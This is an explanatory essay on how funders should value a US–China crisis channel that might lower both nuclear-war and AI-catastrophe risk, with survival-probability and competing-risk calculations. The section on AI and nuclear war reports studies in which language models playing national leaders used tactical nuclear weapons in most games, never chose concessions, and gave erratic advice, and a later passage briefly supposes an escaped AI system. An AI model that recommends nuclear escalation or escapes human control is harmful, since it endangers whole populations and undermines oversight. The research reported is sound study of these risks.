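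A hotline also works only if someone answers it. Christian Ruhl of the donor-advice group Founders Pledge gave two examples in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation. After a US spy plane made an emergency landing on the Chinese island of Hainan in 2001, US leaders repeatedly tried to reach their Chinese counterparts and got no answer. Ruhl also quoted a Biden administration official who said that more recent hotlines had "rung kind of endlessly in empty rooms in China". The means of communication already existed, which suggests that buying better equipment wouldn't solve the problem.

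### From a crisis to an AI catastrophe

There is much less evidence that a military crisis makes an AI catastrophe more likely. The argument is that a frightened government would rush AI systems into service, give them more freedom to act, and break off safety talks with its rival. Ruhl thinks international competition could push states to deploy unsafe technology too early. This is plausible given how arms races work, but nobody has measured how much more dangerous AI development becomes during a crisis.

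Between 30 April and 15 July 2026, *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 111 national-security practitioners, most of whom had worked for the US government. Fifty-four percent expected AI to increase the risk of escalation between the United States and China. Respondents ranked AI speeding up decisions beyond human command as the top military danger. The survey had support from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, and its findings are opinions about events that haven't happened.

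Those answers are also mostly about AI making crises worse. The channel programme's co-benefit depends on the reverse effect, that crises increase the risk from AI, so the 54% figure doesn't justify it. Both effects may exist, but each needs its own evidence.

A crisis may also be a sign of high AI risk without being a cause of it. Suppose intense rivalry leads two countries to confront each other at sea and also to build AI recklessly. AI catastrophes would then be more common in futures with crises, even if the crises did not cause them. A channel that prevented the crises but not the rivalry would have no effect on AI risk. Statisticians call this *confounding*, and it is probably the most serious threat to the claim that a crisis channel is a dual-benefit measure.

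### When AI helps to start a nuclear war

The direct path from AI to nuclear war has received far more study. An AI system can be dangerous even without the authority to launch a missile. The Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* describes flawed models, corrupted training data, and new openings for cyber-attacks on nuclear command systems. It also warns that if a country runs its nuclear and conventional forces over the same network, a cyber-attack on the conventional part could look like an attempt to disable its nuclear arsenal.

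SIPRI's *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2025) adds that AI could help conventional weapons strike nuclear command systems, and that a country worried about its ability to retaliate might plan to launch as soon as it detects an attack. That policy leaves very little time to discover that a warning is false.

The promise of human control weakens the direct path without removing it. Many people argue that leaders will never let a machine decide whether to use nuclear weapons. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* claims that Biden and Xi found it easy to rule this out because neither would have considered it anyway. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, 96% of respondents in the 2026 survey said that humans should decide on any use of nuclear weapons. But a leader can make the final decision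 and still rely on a false report from an AI system. For this reason, NTI's *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies*, for which the study team interviewed 32 experts, raises the concern that keeping a human in the loop may be necessary but insufficient.

Experiments with language models give conflicting results. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. Claude Sonnet 4 used tactical nuclear weapons in 86% of its games, Gemini 3 Flash in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. No model ever chose any of the eight concessions available.

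Payne's most relevant result is that GPT-5.2 used tactical weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. However, the games with deadlines also used different crisis scenarios, so he could not fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the scenario. GPT-5.2 reached full-scale nuclear war in two games, both times because a random accident built into the simulation escalated its chosen action to that level.

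Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, found far less willingness to use nuclear weapons. They gave eight models 76 escalation scenarios, in many versions, and asked each model whether to do nothing, threaten or use conventional force, or threaten or use nuclear weapons. Every model chose nuclear use in under 2% of its answers. Nuclear threats were more common, and threats and use together made up 8% to 23% of answers, depending on the model.

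The answers were also unstable. When Jensen and colleagues asked a model the same escalation question five times, all five answers matched for only 43% of prompts. Models chose a nuclear option in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and about 10% when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues also cite a finding, discussed in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), that some models recommend a nuclear strike far less often when they reason in Japanese.

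The two studies' results probably differ largely because of their designs. Payne's models played long games against an opponent and could lose, whereas Jensen's answered one multiple-choice question at a time. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) summarises an earlier set of wargames in which models also responded to one another, over a simulated 14-day crisis, and sometimes escalated suddenly. Neither Payne nor Jensen and colleagues ran human players through the same scenarios. Together the experiments are decent evidence that AI advice in a crisis could be erratic, but they can't show how often a government would follow it.

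### Fear of a rival's AI

A government might also attack because it expects a rival to gain a permanent advantage from AI. It could bomb data centres, or start a wider war while it still thought it could win. The practitioners in the 2026 survey worried that adversaries' AI could erode US technological superiority, but to attack a nuclear-armed country, a government would also have to believe that its rival was close to a decisive lead, that an attack would stop the rival, and that it could bear the retaliation. An analyst should draw this arrow and mark it as speculative.

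A crisis channel might do little to ease fears about a rival's secret AI project. Officials can use a channel to correct a false belief about a missile launch within minutes, but they can't easily prove that a secret AI project is less advanced than the other side fears.

### What a nuclear war would do to AI

A nuclear war could make a later AI catastrophe more likely. The survivors might trust each other less and build AI in greater secrecy, or live under the single dictatorship that Shulman fears. Wargames and surveys provide little evidence about this, because it depends on who survives and what they want.

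It is at least as easy to imagine a nuclear war lowering the risk of AI catastrophe. Advanced AI needs specialised chip factories, huge amounts of electricity and a trade network that a nuclear war would probably wreck. A war over Taiwan could destroy much of the world's capacity to make advanced chips even if it spared most cities. AI development might stop for decades, and the people who restarted it might be more careful.

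Whether a delay counts as a reduction in risk depends on the period the analyst considers. If a war postpones an AI catastrophe from 2040 to 2070, it lowers the probability of an AI catastrophe before 2050 but not the probability of one before 2100. The possibility of such a delay means that in some futures where the channel prevents a war, AI development continues on schedule with its dangers intact, though this does not make the delay a benefit of nuclear war in any ordinary sense.

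### Measures that lower one risk and raise the other

A measure that reduces one risk can also increase the other. Better relations between Washington and Beijing might make war less likely but also end restrictions on selling advanced chips, which would speed up AI development. An attempt to sabotage a rival's AI project might slow a dangerous technology but provoke a military crisis.

Automation can both raise and lower nuclear risk. According to War on the Rocks, giving a computer launch authority makes the threat of retaliation more credible, which could deter an attack. The same computer could respond to a false alarm. AI might also give leaders more time to think by sorting through warning data faster than people can. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) describes a roundtable on how AI tools could reduce nuclear risk and on the dangers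 of putting AI into command systems. A ban on all AI in nuclear forces would prevent accidents caused by AI, but it would also prevent AI from making those forces safer.

Even a crisis channel could encourage leaders to take more risks, because they might expect to talk their way out. Ord thinks that riskier behaviour normally cancels only part of the safety that a measure creates, and rarely outweighs it. An analyst who agrees should still draw an arrow for this effect in the diagram and subtract something from the channel's estimated value.

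### The example in 10,000 futures

All the probabilities in the running example are invented. A severe US–China crisis has a probability of 30%. Nuclear war has a probability of 10% if there is a crisis and 2% if there isn't. For AI catastrophe, the probabilities are 14% and 8%. We assume the crisis is the only connection between the two catastrophes, so once we know whether a crisis happened, learning whether one catastrophe happened doesn't change the probability of the other.

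The results are easiest to see as counts out of 10,000 possible futures:

| | Futures | Nuclear war | AI catastrophe | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe crisis | 3,000 | 300 | 420 | 42 |
| No severe crisis | 7,000 | 140 | 560 | 11 |
| Total | 10,000 | 440 | 980 | 53 |

The overall probability of nuclear war is therefore 4.4%, and that of AI catastrophe is 9.8%. Both occur in 0.53% of futures. If the risks were independent, the chance of both would be 4.4% × 9.8%, or 0.43%, so the shared cause adds about 10 futures in 10,000 where both occur.

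The usual measure of how closely two events go together is the correlation coefficient, which is 0 when they are independent and 1 when they always occur together or not at all. For events N and A with probabilities *n* and *a*, it is:

**correlation = (P(N and A) − *n* × *a*) ÷ √(*n*(1 − *n*) × *a*(1 − *a*))**

Here that is 0.00101 ÷ 0.0610, or about 0.017. The crisis is a powerful cause even though this number looks negligible. A severe crisis makes nuclear war five times as likely, and without such crises there would be 200 nuclear wars in 10,000 futures instead of 440.

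The correlation is small because the crisis usually leads to neither catastrophe. Of the 3,000 futures with a crisis, 2,700 have no nuclear war and 2,580 have no AI catastrophe. A crisis is therefore weak evidence that a particular catastrophe followed, and inferring one catastrophe from the other combines two weak inferences. The crisis has a correlation of about 0.18 with nuclear war and about 0.09 with AI catastrophe, and multiplying them gives 0.017. The two pumps fail less often, but their failures have a higher correlation, about 0.1, because the flood always disables both.

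Even a strong shared cause may not leave the two risks positively correlated, because a nuclear war could itself make a later AI catastrophe less likely. A modest reduction of about a fifth would bring the correlation to zero, and a larger one would make it negative.

The link from severe crises to AI catastrophe deserves the most scrutiny because it has weaker evidence than the link to nuclear war and accounts for about 88% of the value at stake, before any allowance for futures with both catastrophes. In the table, eliminating severe crises would prevent 240 nuclear wars and 180 AI catastrophes, and each AI catastrophe counts for ten nuclear wars in lost value. If the crisis itself caused only a third of the gap between 8% and 14%, and rivalry caused the rest, eliminating crises would prevent 60 AI catastrophes instead of 180.

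### Correlated risks and correlated benefits

The correlation between the two risks can be very different from the correlation between a programme's two benefits. The first is about whether both catastrophes tend to occur in the same futures, and the second is about whether the programme tends to succeed or fail at both tasks together.

Suppose there is a one-in-five chance that officials will use the channel properly, and that it lowers both risks if they do and neither if they don't. The two benefits are then perfectly correlated, even though the correlation between the risks is close to zero. Now suppose the programme instead funds two unrelated projects, one on naval accidents and one on AI incidents, each with its own one-in-five chance of success. The benefits are then independent, even though a military crisis still raises both risks.

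An analyst needs the first correlation to work out how often both catastrophes would occur, which affects the sum of the two benefits. The second leaves the average of that sum almost unchanged but has a large effect on the chance of no benefit. A funder of the single channel has an 80% chance of no benefit, compared with 64% for a funder of the two separate projects. Weak correlation between the two risks does not make the channel a hedge, because one unanswered call could eliminate both benefits.

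### Signs of a badly drawn diagram

- A box is so vague that nobody could tell whether it had changed. "Tension" is the usual culprit. It seems to cause everything, so it can justify any benefit, but no programme can show that it reduced tension by 3%. "Chinese officers answer a US call within an hour" is much narrower, and somebody can check it.

- Nobody can explain how an arrow works. If a proposal claims that a naval hotline makes AI safer, its authors should be able to name the official who would act differently and the AI system that would be safer as a result.

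- Every arrow from the programme lowers risk. The analyst may have left out the harmful effects, or asked only the programme's supporters.

- An arrow connects two things that rise and fall together, and the analyst hasn't considered whether a third thing, such as rivalry, causes both.

- The diagram goes round in a circle. Fear of AI can lead to a crisis, which speeds up AI development, which creates more fear. That may be true, but the analyst has to give each box a date before estimating anything, or the same effect will go round again and again.

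- The probability on an arrow comes from a source that defined the event differently.

- Deleting an arrow doesn't change the final estimate. The analyst probably chose the estimate first and drew the diagram to match.

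## Add the two benefits with a survival-probability model

The channel programme slightly lowers both the chance of nuclear war and the chance of AI catastrophe. For most real programmes, adding the two reductions will give an answer close to the right one. To find out how close, an analyst has to calculate the survival probability, the chance that neither catastrophe happens.

It is simplest to begin with two catastrophes that each destroy everything. Let *a* and *b* be their probabilities. If they are independent, then:

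**survival = (1 − *a*) × (1 − *b*)**

Multiplying this out gives 1 − *a* − *b* + *ab*, so the total risk is *a* + *b* − *ab*. The *ab* term is the share of futures that would suffer both catastrophes, which a plain sum counts twice.

The same rule works for any number of independent dangers. *Universal Doomsday* (2013) estimates how many civilisations last a long time by multiplying the fractions that survive each threat.

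Now suppose a measure lowers the first risk by *x* and the second by *y*. Survival rises by:

**gain = *x*(1 − *b*) + *y*(1 − *a*) + *xy***

Lowering the first risk helps only in futures that escape the second, so the formula multiplies *x* by 1 − *b*. Likewise, it multiplies *y* by the probability of escaping the first risk. The small final term covers futures in which both catastrophes would have happened and the measure prevents both.

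The table shows what happens when a measure cuts each of two independent risks by a tenth.

| Starting risks | Risks afterwards | Survival before | Survival after | Real gain | Gain by simple addition | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% and 1% | 9% and 0.9% | 89.1% | 90.2% | 1.08 points | 1.1 points | About 2% |
| 50% and 20% | 45% and 18% | 40% | 45.1% | 5.1 points | 7 points | 37% |

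The error is too small to change a funding decision when the risks are smaller, but it accounts for nearly two of the seven points when they are larger.

Adding the gains in overall survival that each risk reduction would produce on its own gives a total that is only slightly too low, even for large risks. In the second row, a measure that cut only the 50% risk would raise survival by 4 points, and one that cut only the 20% risk would raise it by 1 point. The total is 5 points, compared with the actual 5.1. A funder who receives one estimate from a nuclear specialist and another from an AI specialist should therefore ask whether each number is a fall in a separate risk or a gain in overall survival, because adding the falls in risk overstates the combined benefit.

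Toby Ord discusses these effects in Appendix D of *The Precipice*. When risks are high, the value of reducing one of them depends heavily on its size and on the other risks, but when all the risks are close to zero, this makes very little difference. In an extreme case, independent risks of 90% and 10% give a total risk of 91%. Eliminating the 90% risk lowers the total to 10%, a gain of 81 percentage points, while eliminating the 10% risk lowers it to 90%, a gain of 1 percentage point. Eliminating the larger risk is therefore 81 times as valuable, even though that risk is only nine times as large.

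### When the risks are correlated

Nuclear war and AI catastrophe have a shared cause in the running example, so the chance of both is a little higher than *ab*. The difference between the true chance of both and *ab* is the *covariance*, *C*. Adding it to the product gives a formula that works whether or not the risks are independent:

**survival = (1 − *a*) × (1 − *b*) + *C***

In the invented example, nuclear war has a probability of 4.4% and AI catastrophe 9.8%. Multiplying the probabilities of avoiding each, 95.6% and 90.2%, gives 86.2%, and the covariance adds 0.1 percentage points. The probability of survival is therefore 86.3% and the total risk is 13.7%, compared with 14.2% from simple addition.

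For given values of *a* and *b*, a positive covariance raises survival because the two catastrophes occur together in more futures, which leaves more futures with neither. This doesn't make a shared cause beneficial, because the shared cause also increases *a* and *b*. Without any severe crises, the survival probability in the same example would be 90.2%.

Whatever the correlation, the total risk is at least the larger of the two risks and at most their sum. It equals the larger risk if the less likely catastrophe happens only in futures where the more likely one also happens, and it equals the sum if the two never happen in the same future. Risks of 50% and 20% therefore give a total between 50% and 70%, or 60% if the risks are independent.

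These limits allow a quick check when nobody knows the correlation. *Open questions in chapter 6 of The Precipice*, a set of reading notes, describes a test in which the analyst compares the results under independence, full correlation and full anti-correlation. If the decision is the same in all three cases, the analyst doesn't need to estimate the correlation. According to the notes, Ord expects most pairs of existential risks to have some positive correlation.

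A measure that works on a shared cause, for example by making crises rarer, changes the covariance between the two risks as well as the risks themselves, so it is a mistake to estimate the covariance once and treat it as fixed. It is safer to calculate the outcome with a crisis and the outcome without one, and then change how often each occurs.

### When a catastrophe destroys only part of the future

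Correlation alone does not prevent expected losses from being added. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes two cases. If the total loss is a sum of separate losses and none is counted twice, the expected total is the sum of the expected losses, even if the losses are correlated. If the total depends on how the losses combine, the analyst needs to know the probability of each combination.

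Expected losses from two risks can't simply be added when the losses overlap, whether or not the risks are correlated. If two houses on a dry hillside might burn in the same fire season, their risks are strongly correlated, but the total expected damage is still the sum of the expected damage to each house. Adding the expected damage from two possible fires in one house would overstate the total, because a second fire can't destroy a house that has already burned down. Losses from nuclear war and AI catastrophe overlap in the same way, but only partly, because a nuclear war would usually leave intact most of what an AI catastrophe could destroy.

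The survival formula does not account for that difference. EA Forum's *Total existential risk* explains that comparing risks by their contribution to a total assumes they differ in probability but not severity. This assumption is usually reasonable for existential catastrophes, since extinction and permanent collapse are both vastly worse than a future that goes well. It is unreasonable in the running example because one loss is ten times the other.

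The remedy is to multiply what each catastrophe leaves behind. A nuclear war leaves 90% of the future's value, and an AI catastrophe leaves none. If both happen, the remainder is 90% × 0, so the loss is 100%. Simple addition would make it 110%. The correct expected loss is:

**expected loss = 10% × P(nuclear war) + P(AI catastrophe) − 10% × P(both)**

Only a tenth of the overlap needs to be subtracted, because preventing a nuclear war would have saved only a tenth of the future's value.

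### The value of the channel programme

For the last invented input, suppose that spending $10 million on the programme lowers the chance of a severe US–China crisis by 0.1 percentage point, from 30% to 29.9%. All the figures below follow from this assumption and the invented probabilities in the causal diagram. A future with neither catastrophe counts as 100% of the value.

1. **The nuclear part.** A crisis raises the chance of nuclear war from 2% to 10%, a difference of 8 points. One thousandth of that is 0.8 basis points of probability. Since a nuclear war destroys a tenth of future value, the benefit is 0.08 basis points of value.

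2. **The AI part.** A crisis raises the chance of AI catastrophe from 8% to 14%, a difference of 6 points. One thousandth of that is 0.60 basis points of probability. An AI catastrophe destroys all future value, so the benefit is also 0.60 basis points of value.

3. **The sum.** The two parts add up to 0.68 basis points.

4. **The overlap.** Both catastrophes happen in 1.4% of futures with a crisis and 0.16% of futures without one. One thousandth of the difference is about 0.12 basis points, and a tenth of that, 0.01, comes off the sum. The exact figure is 0.67 basis points.

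A shorter calculation gives the same answer and serves as a check. The average future with a severe crisis retains 85.1% of its value (99% × 86%), and the average future without one retains 91.8% (99.8% × 92%). The gap is just under 6.7 percentage points, and one thousandth of that is 0.67 basis points.

The programme therefore costs about $15 million per basis point. A funder who counted only its intended effect on nuclear war would estimate 0.08 basis points for the same money, or $125 million per basis point. Including the co-benefit makes the programme look more than eight times as cost-effective.

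The correction for overlap is worth about 2%, and correlation can't make it very large. If no future ever suffered both catastrophes, the benefit would be the full 0.68. If every nuclear war happened in a future that also had an AI catastrophe, preventing the war alone would save nothing and the benefit would be 0.60. (Had the example treated nuclear war as a total loss, simple addition would have overstated the gain by about 10%.)

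### Which inputs matter

Changes to the causal links can distort the estimate far more. The table omits the small overlap correction to make the two parts easy to compare.

| Assumption | Nuclear part | AI part | Sum, in basis points | Cost per basis point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original inputs | 0.08 | 0.60 | 0.68 | $15 million |
| The crisis has half the effect on nuclear war | 0.04 | 0.60 | 0.64 | $16 million |
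| One point of the AI risk was really nuclear war | 0.08 | 0.50 | 0.58 | $17 million |
| Crises cause a third of the difference in AI risk, and rivalry causes the rest | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.28 | $36 million |
| The crisis has a tenth of the effect on AI catastrophe | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.14 | $71 million |
| The crisis has no effect on AI catastrophe | 0.08 | 0 | 0.08 | $125 million |

The third row shows the error of entering one scenario under both risks. Suppose an AI specialist's 14% for a crisis includes one percentage point for AI-triggered nuclear wars, which the nuclear specialist's 10% already covers. Removing the duplicate lowers the AI figure to 13% and gives a correct sum of 0.58, so the original 0.68 was 17% too high. The error is this large because the AI column treats every event in it as the loss of the whole future, which gives the duplicated wars ten times their proper weight.

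Most of the programme's value depends on the AI link, which has the weakest evidence. Cutting that link to a tenth of its size removes four fifths of that value, while halving the nuclear link barely changes it.

An analyst with a week to improve the estimate should therefore spend most of it on that link rather than on refining the probability of nuclear war. One way to do this is to work backwards from the funder's limit. If the funder will pay up to $50 million per basis point, for instance, the programme has to deliver at least 0.2 basis points. The nuclear part supplies 0.08, so the AI part must supply the other 0.12, a fifth of what the example assumes. The funder then only has to decide whether the AI link is at least a fifth as strong as assumed, which is easier than choosing an exact strength.

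The result also depends on the channel preventing crises, and many hotlines are meant for crises that have already begun. Suppose the programme leaves the frequency of crises at 30% but makes war within a crisis slightly less likely, by just enough to prevent the same number of nuclear wars. The nuclear benefit stays at about 0.08 basis points, but the AI benefit disappears because the crisis still happens and frightened governments still rush their AI systems into service. To keep the co-benefit, the programme's backers would have to show that officials also use the channel to restrain that rush.

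A channel might also lower AI risk directly, if one government used it to warn the other about an escaped AI system. The example doesn't count this benefit, because it connects the programme to AI catastrophe only through a crisis. Including it would require a new arrow in the diagram and separate evidence for that arrow, which the 6-point difference between futures with and without a crisis can't provide.

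### When the catastrophes happen

So far the probabilities have covered a whole period without any dates. To include timing, statisticians use a *hazard rate*, the chance per year that something happens given that it hasn't happened yet. If AI catastrophe has a constant rate *h*ᴬ and nuclear war a constant rate *h*ᴺ, and the two are independent, the chance that neither has happened after *t* years is:

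**survival to year *t* = e^(−(*h*ᴬ + *h*ᴺ) × *t*)**

This is the product rule again, with each catastrophe contributing its own factor. Survival does not depend on which catastrophe would have come first.

The order does affect how large each risk appears to be. Medical researchers meet this problem under the name *competing risks*, because a patient who dies of a heart attack can't later die of cancer. *Reflection on modern methods* (2021) defines the *cumulative incidence* of a cause as the probability of failing from that cause before a given time. With constant rates, the chance that nuclear war is the first catastrophe and happens by year *t* is:

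**nuclear war first = *h*ᴺ ÷ (*h*ᴺ + *h*ᴬ) × (1 − survival to year *t*)**

Suppose, for illustration, that each catastrophe has a rate of 1% a year. Over 50 years, nuclear war comes first in 31.6% of futures and AI catastrophe comes first in another 31.6%. If the AI rate doubles to 2%, nuclear war comes first in only 25.9% of futures, even though its rate in any year before a catastrophe is still 1%. As *Causal Fairness for Survival Analysis* (2026) notes, raising the rate of one kind of event necessarily lowers the cumulative incidence of the others.

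This can make a good programme look harmful. Suppose there is a 40% chance of AI catastrophe before 2050, and a 10% chance of nuclear war after 2050 in the worlds that avoid it. Nuclear war then happens in 6% of all futures. A programme that halves the AI risk to 20% leaves more worlds in which nuclear war could happen, so its share of all futures rises to 8%. The total risk falls from 46% to 28%, but an evaluator who looked only at nuclear war would conclude that the programme had raised the risk by 2 percentage points. The total falls by 18 points instead of 20 because some of the additional worlds that avoid AI catastrophe later have a nuclear war.

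For the same reason, an analyst needs to know whether a published probability allows for another catastrophe happening first. *A causal framework for classical statistical estimands in failure time settings* (2018) distinguishes between an event's risk when nothing else can prevent it and its risk when other events may happen first. The product rule requires the first kind. The second kind gives the probability that a particular catastrophe comes first. Only one catastrophe can come first, so the analyst should add these probabilities.

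In the running example, independent risks of 4.4% and 9.8% with constant rates give first-catastrophe probabilities of about 4.2% and 9.6%. These add up to 13.8%, the correct total for independent risks. An analyst who put 4.2% and 9.6% into the product rule would get 13.4%, which allows for the overlap twice. This mistake is easy to make with extinction forecasts. Humanity can go extinct only once, so a forecaster's probabilities for extinction from different causes should already add up to the total probability of extinction. Forecasts of wars or disasters that kill a tenth of humanity are different, because the world could suffer one and later the other.

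Observing events can't settle whether the risks are independent, either. According to *Generic solution of the heterogeneity-induced competing risk problem in survival analysis* (2013), even with records of thousands of patients, researchers can't separate the risks from one another without further information or assumptions. One simple option is to assume that the risks are independent. Analysts of global catastrophes make the same assumption without such records, so they have even less to check it against.

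### How long the nuclear benefits last

A crisis channel reduces nuclear risk only while that risk remains and there is still a future to protect. An early AI catastrophe would end that period. An early success with AI might also end it, if systems that stayed under human control helped governments verify disarmament or settle disputes that could lead to war. A funder who expects the channel to keep delivering nuclear benefits until 2100 is therefore counting benefits that may never occur.

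If AI ends the period at a constant rate of *r* a year, by catastrophe or success, the average number of years that count within a horizon of *T* years is:

**expected years of benefit = (1 − e^(−*r* × *T*)) ÷ *r***

With a 50-year horizon and an invented AI catastrophe rate of 0.2% a year, a steady reduction in nuclear risk provides benefits for about 48 years on average, so the catastrophe risk alone makes little difference. Adding an invented 3% chance each year that AI brings a lasting end to the danger of nuclear war cuts the average to about 25 years, which makes the same reduction worth about half as much. If the original nuclear probabilities ignored that possibility, the nuclear part of the channel's value would fall from 0.08 to roughly 0.04 basis points.

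A forecaster asked about nuclear war by 2100 might already have accounted for AI transforming the world, in which case a second discount would be wrong. Advanced AI is also far from certain to end nuclear danger. It might help one side find the other's submarines, which would make the remaining years more dangerous and the channel more valuable during them.

Short timelines affect the AI benefit too. If the dangerous period in AI development lasts only five years and officials take three years to make the channel work, they have two years to use it. Spending money to start earlier could then be worth more than spending it on a better channel. If Shulman is right about the aftermath of nuclear war, short timelines could also make preventing a war more valuable, because a war just before the development of very powerful AI would matter more than one decades later. A constant rate leaves out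 these differences between years.

### How people divide money between risks

Most people don't use the product rule unaided. In *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025) worked out the best way to divide a budget among several independent risks and tested whether ordinary Americans came close to it.

In Elga and colleagues' model, each risk *i* has a starting survival probability *s*, and spending raises that probability in proportion to the risk's *addressability*, *a*. The aim is to maximise the product of all the survival probabilities. The best allocation depends on each risk's ratio *s* ÷ *a*, which they call *complacency*. Money goes first to the risk with the lowest complacency. Spending on a risk raises its complacency, and once it equals the next lowest, the two risks receive equal funding until their complacency reaches that of a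 third.

It makes sense to spend more on the more addressable risk, but the dependence on survival is less intuitive. Elga and colleagues give the example of two catastrophes with survival probabilities of 4% and 40%. Raising the 4% by five points to 9% is better than raising the 40% by forty points to 80%, because the first makes the chance of surviving both 3.6% (9% × 40%) and the second makes it only 3.2% (4% × 80%).

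In a milder example, $100 million could raise the chance of surviving one risk from 50% to 75%, or of surviving another from 60% to 84%. The complacencies are 2 and 2.5, so the rule gives $75 million to the first risk and $25 million to the second. Overall survival is then 45.4%. An even split does only slightly worse, at 45.0%, but the gap grows when the risks differ more.

The experiments used 120 problems of this kind, each with three risks and a hypothetical budget of $100 million. In the first experiment, 783 people each solved six problems after passing a comprehension check. They spread the money too evenly. Elga and colleagues measured the spread by entropy, which is 0 when all the money goes to one risk and about 1.10 when it is split equally among the three. Average entropy was 1.03 for the participants' allocations and 0.83 for the best allocations. Participants gave more to risks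 on which money had a larger effect, but they responded much too weakly to low chances of survival.

A simple model in which people weigh survival and addressability as separate considerations matched the participants' answers better than the optimal rule did. The answers did not fit another possible explanation, that participants had misunderstood the task and were maximising the sum of the survival probabilities. Someone doing that would put the whole budget into the most addressable risk.

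The second experiment tested two presentations meant to help people allocate the budget. One group of 797 people saw the effects of spending as increases in the chance of avoiding each disaster. Another 492 also saw the factor by which the full budget would multiply that chance, which gave them most of the calculation they needed. Neither presentation improved the allocations, and 59% of those who tried the version with multiplying factors failed an attention check, compared with about a third in the other versions. Across both experiments, 2,072 people gave usable answers.

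The participants were members of the public, and Elga and colleagues say researchers should repeat the work with policymakers. Their model also assumes that every extra dollar does as much good as the last, which is rarely true. If returns diminish, spreading the money is more sensible than these results suggest.

Vasco Grilo raised a more basic objection when Elga posted the findings on the EA Forum. The three risks in the illustrated problem leave humanity with a 0.08% chance of survival, and Grilo thinks the real chance of surviving the near future is close to 100%. He expanded the product for two risks and argued that if neither is above about 10%, the chance of survival rises by roughly the sum of the two reductions. He would therefore ignore the product and spend on whichever risk each dollar reduces most.

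Elga agreed that the difference is modest at that level. He calculated that if one risk has a survival probability of 90% and another 99%, a small improvement to the first raises overall survival by 10% more than the same improvement to the second. If the first were at 80%, the advantage would be about 24%. Grilo's rule is good enough for the channel programme, whose invented risks are both below 10%. Reducing the probability of AI catastrophe by one basis point raises survival about 6% more than reducing the probability of nuclear war by the same amount. That advantage is small compared with the tenfold difference in how much of the future each destroys.

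Elga and colleagues recommend showing decision-makers complete budgets, each labelled with its estimated effect on overall risk, instead of a list of projects with a risk reduction for each. This would suit dual-benefit measures even at low levels of risk. The channel programme would appear once in a complete budget, with one cost and one effect on overall risk, whereas separate nuclear and AI lists would each include it at its full $10 million cost.

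## Allow for the catastrophes that remain

The estimate of 0.67 basis points for the channel programme covers only nuclear war and AI catastrophe. An engineered pandemic or a danger nobody has thought of yet could also end civilisation. This *background risk* can raise or lower the channel's value.

If a catastrophe would leave no survivors, other dangers make preventing it less valuable, because whatever is saved may be lost to them anyway. If people would survive it but be poorer, other dangers can make preventing it more valuable, because another loss does more harm to people who have already lost a great deal.

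### Catastrophes that end everything

Suppose there is an independent 10% chance that a pandemic during the same period destroys all future value. The channel's benefit then counts only in the 90% of futures without such a pandemic, so it falls from 0.67 to 0.60 basis points.

An analyst can easily make this deduction twice. If their estimate of the future's expected value already accounts for the pandemic, that estimate is 10% lower and the channel still saves 0.67 basis points of it, so multiplying by 90% again would be a mistake.

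The risk of a pandemic also lowers the value of a project on testing AI models by the same tenth, so it can't change which of the two projects a funder should prefer. It matters when the funder compares either project with malaria nets, which do most of their good within a few years.

### Danger in every century

Later centuries can reduce the value of the channel much more than one pandemic does. In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad argues that people who think existential risk is very high should usually think that reducing it is worth less. He starts from a model by Toby Ord with three assumptions: every century of human existence has the same value *v*, every century carries the same risk *r*, and every existential catastrophe is an extinction. Adding up the centuries, each multiplied by the chance of surviving to the end of it, gives:

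**value of the future = *v* × (1 − *r*) ÷ *r***

With a risk of 20% a century, the future is worth only four centuries. With a risk of 0.1%, it is worth 999.

Now suppose somebody cuts this century's risk by a fraction *f* and leaves later centuries as they were. The gain is:

**value of the cut = *f* × *v***

The gain does not depend on the level of risk. A higher *r* means more risk to remove but a shorter future to save, and the two effects cancel exactly. Halving a 20% risk and halving a 2% risk are each worth half a century. Even eliminating this century's risk gains only one century, because later centuries remain just as dangerous.

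Pessimism about the risk lowers a measure's value more if the measure removes a fixed number of basis points. Its value is then the size of the reduction multiplied by *v* ÷ *r*, so removing one basis point is worth 100 times as much when the risk is 0.2% as when it is 20%.

The value of the channel programme depends heavily on the risk in later centuries. If its invented probabilities cover this century and the risk in each later century is 20%, a future that gets through this century is worth five centuries on average, counting this one, and 0.67 basis points of it is worth about 12 days of civilisation. If the risk in each later century is 0.1%, the same 0.67 basis points is worth nearly seven years.

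Thorstad also considers futures in which each century is worth more than the last. Under linear growth, the tenth century from now is worth ten times as much as this one, and under quadratic growth, a hundred times as much. The table gives the value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth, as a multiple of the present century's value.

| Risk per century | No growth | Linear growth | Quadratic growth |
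|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.1 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| 2% | 0.1 | 5 | 495 |
| 0.2% | 0.1 | 50 | 49,950 |

Growth raises the value of the cut in every row, but least for the pessimist. The better someone expects the future to be, the more reason they have to care whether people survive to enjoy it.

Making the reduction permanent helps less than one might expect. Thorstad calculates that a measure that permanently cut the risk per century from 20% to 18% would be worth five ninths of a century. A crisis channel would probably not outlast the two governments that built it, so its effect would not be permanent.

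### A biosecurity estimate, recalculated

In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) applied the argument to a well-known estimate by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie. They considered spending $250 billion to cut the risk of biological extinction by 1% of its level, and assumed that extinction would mean the loss of 10¹⁶ years of life (10 billion people living for another million years). If the risk is 2% a century, the top of the range in one of their models, the spending would lower it to 1.98% and cost about 12.5 cents per year of life saved.

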